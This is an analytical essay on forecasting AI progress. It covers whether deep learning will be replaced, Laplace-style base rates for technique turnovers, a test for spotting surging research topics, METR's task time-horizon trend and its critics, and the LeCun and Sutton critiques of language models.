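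The most quoted forecast of a turnover appeared in January 2019 in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019). Hao counted words in the abstracts of AI papers in a large open archive and concluded that each decade had essentially had its own technique: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos told her that the 2020s should be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end.

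The decade has three years left, but no other family of methods has begun to replace deep learning. Hao's data also gave the forecast little support. The archive's AI section starts in 1993, so her counts cannot show which technique led in the first three of those decades. Her chart of methods shows what the article calls "steady competition" in the 1990s and 2000s. Bai's analysis of NeurIPS papers puts the best years of Bayesian methods at about 2006 to 2015, well after the 1990s.

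Hao's report that reinforcement learning was gaining momentum held up better. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Khanbayov and Kurban found 138 papers on it in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so its share of papers rose only from 5.6 to 6.1 per cent.

Enthusiasts for deep learning made bad forecasts too. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still competing for radiologists in 2025. That year Hinton said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

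### The base rate

A forecaster with no opinion about current methods can still ask how often turnovers have happened. Hao's list has six periods and therefore five turnovers, one in each decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. *Laplace's rule of succession* turns such a record into a probability. If an event has happened in *s* of *n* trials, and all values of its underlying probability seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that it happens in the next trial is

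(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This formula gives the two-thirds in the earlier example of a coin that came up heads in three of four flips. For five turnovers in five decades, it gives a probability of 6/7, or 86 per cent, that a turnover will occur in the 2020s.

That is too high, because Hao's list names a different technique for each decade, which guarantees a turnover in almost every one. The list also separates symbolic methods from knowledge-based systems, although expert systems were symbolic AI, and puts Bayesian networks and support vector machines in separate decades, although they spread at much the same time.

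A better method ignores the decades and assumes that turnovers occur at random with a constant average rate. If the rate is *r* per year, the probability of no turnover in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). At one turnover per ten years, the probability of none in the 14 years since AlexNet is *e*^−1.4, or about 25 per cent, so the gap is only weak evidence that turnovers have stopped. The same rate gives a 26 per cent chance of at least one turnover in the last three years of the 2020s.

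The answer also depends on what counts as a turnover. In the table, the rate is the number of turnovers divided by the 69 years since Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron.

| Way of counting | Turnovers since 1957 | Chance of another within 3 years | Chance of another within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao's list, with overlapping methods merged | 3 | 12% | 35% |
| Hao's list as it stands | 5 | 20% | 52% |
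| Hao's list plus the move to transformers | 6 | 23% | 58% |

The first row lists the turnovers from perceptrons to symbolic AI, from symbolic AI to statistical methods, and from statistical methods to deep learning. No row includes the neural-network revival of 1986.

Transformers could count as a turnover because they replaced recurrent networks for language within a few years and then spread to images. If they count, Domingos was largely right that the 2020s would have a new technique, although Google's transformer paper predates his forecast. Laplace's rule would then give a 7/8 probability of a turnover in the 2030s. But a transformer, like the networks it replaced, is a neural network trained by backpropagation, and researchers who adopted it kept their processors, their software and most of their skills. Anyone who counts this change within a model family should also count earlier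 ones, such as the move from exact to approximate inference in graphical models. Including them would raise the estimated rate of turnovers, but the predicted turnovers would matter much less.

The constant rate is a guess. Companies now own large stocks of chips designed for neural networks, which may make a turnover less likely than in the 1990s, but far more people are looking for new methods, which may make one more likely. The table supports only the rough conclusion that a turnover is quite possible within ten years and unlikely within three. It does not show which family would win.

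### Early warnings in conference papers

If new topics leave signs in the literature before they take off, a forecaster could do better than a base rate. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for such signs in 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025, drawn from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, and the main conferences on language processing (ACL) and computer vision (CVPR). A program extracted key phrases from each paper's title and keywords and merged different wordings of the same topic.

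Some topics grew suddenly. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year mentioned language models in their key phrases, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Diffusion models went from almost no papers before 2021 to 128 in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. The share of all papers on diffusion models fell from 11.8 per cent in 2024 to 10.6 per cent in 2025, because the conferences grew faster than the topic.

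Khanbayov and Kurban then designed a test for spotting a surge in advance. They flagged a topic if it met four conditions:

1. It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
2. Its count had multiplied by at least 2.5 in one of the last two years.
3. It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
4. It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

The test covered the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022. A topic "exploded" if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022.

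| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The test's *precision*, the share of flagged topics that exploded, was 27 per cent. Its *recall*, the share of explosions that it had flagged, was 63 per cent. Since 13.5 per cent of all topics exploded, a flagged topic was twice as likely to explode as one picked at random, but almost three-quarters of the flags were false alarms. Federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without collecting their data, was one of these, peaking at 2.5 times its 2022 count.

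Even this modest result probably overstates how well the method works. The five conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic that only kept its share of papers would have come most of the way to tripling its count. Khanbayov and Kurban say they set the thresholds using only data up to 2021. But they chose the four conditions after studying five known surges, including language models and a technique for representing three-dimensional scenes that emerged only in 2024. Their choice of conditions therefore depended partly on what happened in the years used for testing.

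Applied to 2025, the test flags 126 topics. If the precision stays at 27 per cent, about 34 of them will explode. Khanbayov and Kurban single out a few for 2026 to 2028:

| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (models that compute for longer before answering) | 47 | 216 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network computes its outputs) | 27 | 100 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (fetching documents before answering) | 22 | 97 |
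| Language models that handle images and other media | 12 | 67 |
| Agents (models that carry out tasks of many steps) | 12 | 51 |
| State space models (an alternative to the transformer) | 11 | 42 |
| World models (networks that predict how an environment will change) | 10 | 40 |

Two of their predictions include numbers that readers can check against later proceedings. They expect reasoning to reach 500 or more papers a year by 2026 or 2027, and interpretability to reach 300 to 500 by 2027.

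All of these topics belong to deep learning. State space models might replace transformers, but they too are neural networks. The test is also bad at detecting comebacks, because its first condition excludes any topic with a long history. That is why it missed interpretability, even though the number of papers on it grew 4.4-fold. In 2010, it would have excluded "neural networks", though it might have caught the newer label "deep learning".

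### Predicting methods and predicting abilities

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that machines' future abilities are probably easier to predict over long periods than which methods will win, because the economic incentives are to achieve particular abilities. Telephone companies wanted accurate speech recognition and did not much care whether it came from mixture models or neural networks. If one method stalls, the demand remains, and researchers try something else.

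Turnovers can still upset such forecasts. The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. Extending that trend would have given about 23.4 per cent for 2012. The old methods did worse than that, at 26.2 per cent, and AlexNet did much better, at 15.3 per cent.

Long-range forecasts of human-level AI have a worse record, though it is better than its reputation. In a companion study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, so his forecast had moved from 16 years ahead to 24.

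Not everybody was so hopeful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. Fifty years later, in 2022, few people would have disagreed with the last group.

Some famous overstatements are doubtful too. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained several errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon said in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs.

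Muehlhauser also found that the second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mainly about useful expert systems and much less about human-level machines. Some of these systems succeeded, including one that configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving an estimated $40 million a year. The common argument that current AI forecasts must be too optimistic because past ones always were therefore rests largely on one generation of researchers. About 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

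More recent forecasts have been too optimistic in some areas and too pessimistic in others. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* compared machine-learning researchers' predictions with events. Text generation and coding advanced faster than the researchers expected, while game playing and robotics advanced more slowly. The assessment still gives them slight credit for knowing which areas would move fastest. Shuffling their predicted dates among the milestones produced a *Brier score*, a measure of forecasting error where lower is better, of 0.31.

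### Extending a line

Many forecasters now skip the question of methods and extend a measured trend. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, mostly in software, and use the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length.
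2. Run an AI agent on every task six times.
3. Fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This is the model's *time horizon*.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The model may also succeed every time on some tasks of that length and never on others.

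Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the 3.6-month pace lasted another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At METR's original estimate of a doubling about every seven months, it would reach only about 89 hours.

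On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, used this trend to predict that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The long-run trend alone implied a little under 20. In March, after one new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours, however, is close to her original median. The comparison is only approximate because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but extending the trend, with a small allowance for faster recent progress, worked better over ten months than she had feared.

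The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, such an error would shift the date when models reach any given horizon by only about four months. It matters more for judging which jobs a model can do today.

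It is less clear how well the line describes ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected.

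The 80 per cent threshold exaggerates the gap between benchmarks and real work, though Naam is right that real work is much messier. If a quarter of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible as described, or need information that the agent lacks, no agent can complete 80 per cent of them. The share of tasks completed is easier to interpret. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents had finished 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. By that measure, agents perform well below the level METR found, but progress is still fast.

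Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore use reinforcement learning. METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

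### The dispute over language models

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, two of the most prominent critics of language models, have excellent records on other questions. LeCun kept working on neural networks when few others would, and Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. Both expect a different kind of system to replace language models.

LeCun said at Davos in January 2025 that the current approach had perhaps three to five years left, after which nobody sensible would use a language model as the central part of an AI system. He argues that such models do not understand the physical world, cannot plan properly and lack lasting memory. He also argues mathematically that longer answers are more likely to go wrong. If each word has a small chance *e* of taking an answer off course, and no later word can bring it back, an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one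 in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer stays correct 37 per cent of the time and a 10,000-word answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

The formula is correct, but its assumption that errors are permanent has not held. Current agents run tests and correct the failures they find, and they could not complete day-long programming tasks otherwise. LeCun has also underestimated language models before. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer such questions.

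The phrase "dead end," which headlines often attribute to Sutton as well, comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who used it to introduce his September 2025 interview with Sutton. Sutton argued that language models learn to imitate what people have written, have no goal in the world, and in ordinary use do not learn from the consequences of their actions. Animals learn from consequences throughout their lives, and he expects systems that do the same to overtake language models. Many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support of language models because the models use so much computation. Sutton replied that the models also depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge, so if other systems overtake them, that could be another example of the lesson.

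Developers have partly met this objection by using reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers, so that the models do learn from results. But the learning mostly stops when the developer releases the model, and it works best where checking is easy. METR's findings on tasks requiring judgement are what one would expect from Sutton's argument.

Others think progress will continue whether or not a new method arrives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses an early November report by METR on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop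 a further speed-up. Anthropic redacted part of the evidence, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. If it is roughly right, the need for a new family of methods would not hold up progress, because AI systems would help to find one. Mowshowitz, who finds this prospect alarming, says a naive extrapolation would put full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away.

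The two sides disagree less about the next model family than the phrase "dead end" suggests. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models. The design he favours is a neural network, trained by backpropagation, that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next rather than every word or pixel. Sutton's group at the University of Alberta showed in 2024 that standard deep networks gradually lose their ability to learn when training never stops. Its remedy keeps backpropagation and most of the network but continually resets a small number of little-used units. If either man proved right, the change would be more like the arrival of transformers than the fall of support vector machines.

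They disagree more about whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to work that nobody can score automatically. The critics have identified a real weakness, but they have predicted poorly what language models would learn to do. LeCun's forecast is due to be tested between January 2028 and January 2030. Nearly two years after he made it, language models are still the central part of the leading AI systems, and that would have to change quickly for his forecast to come true.
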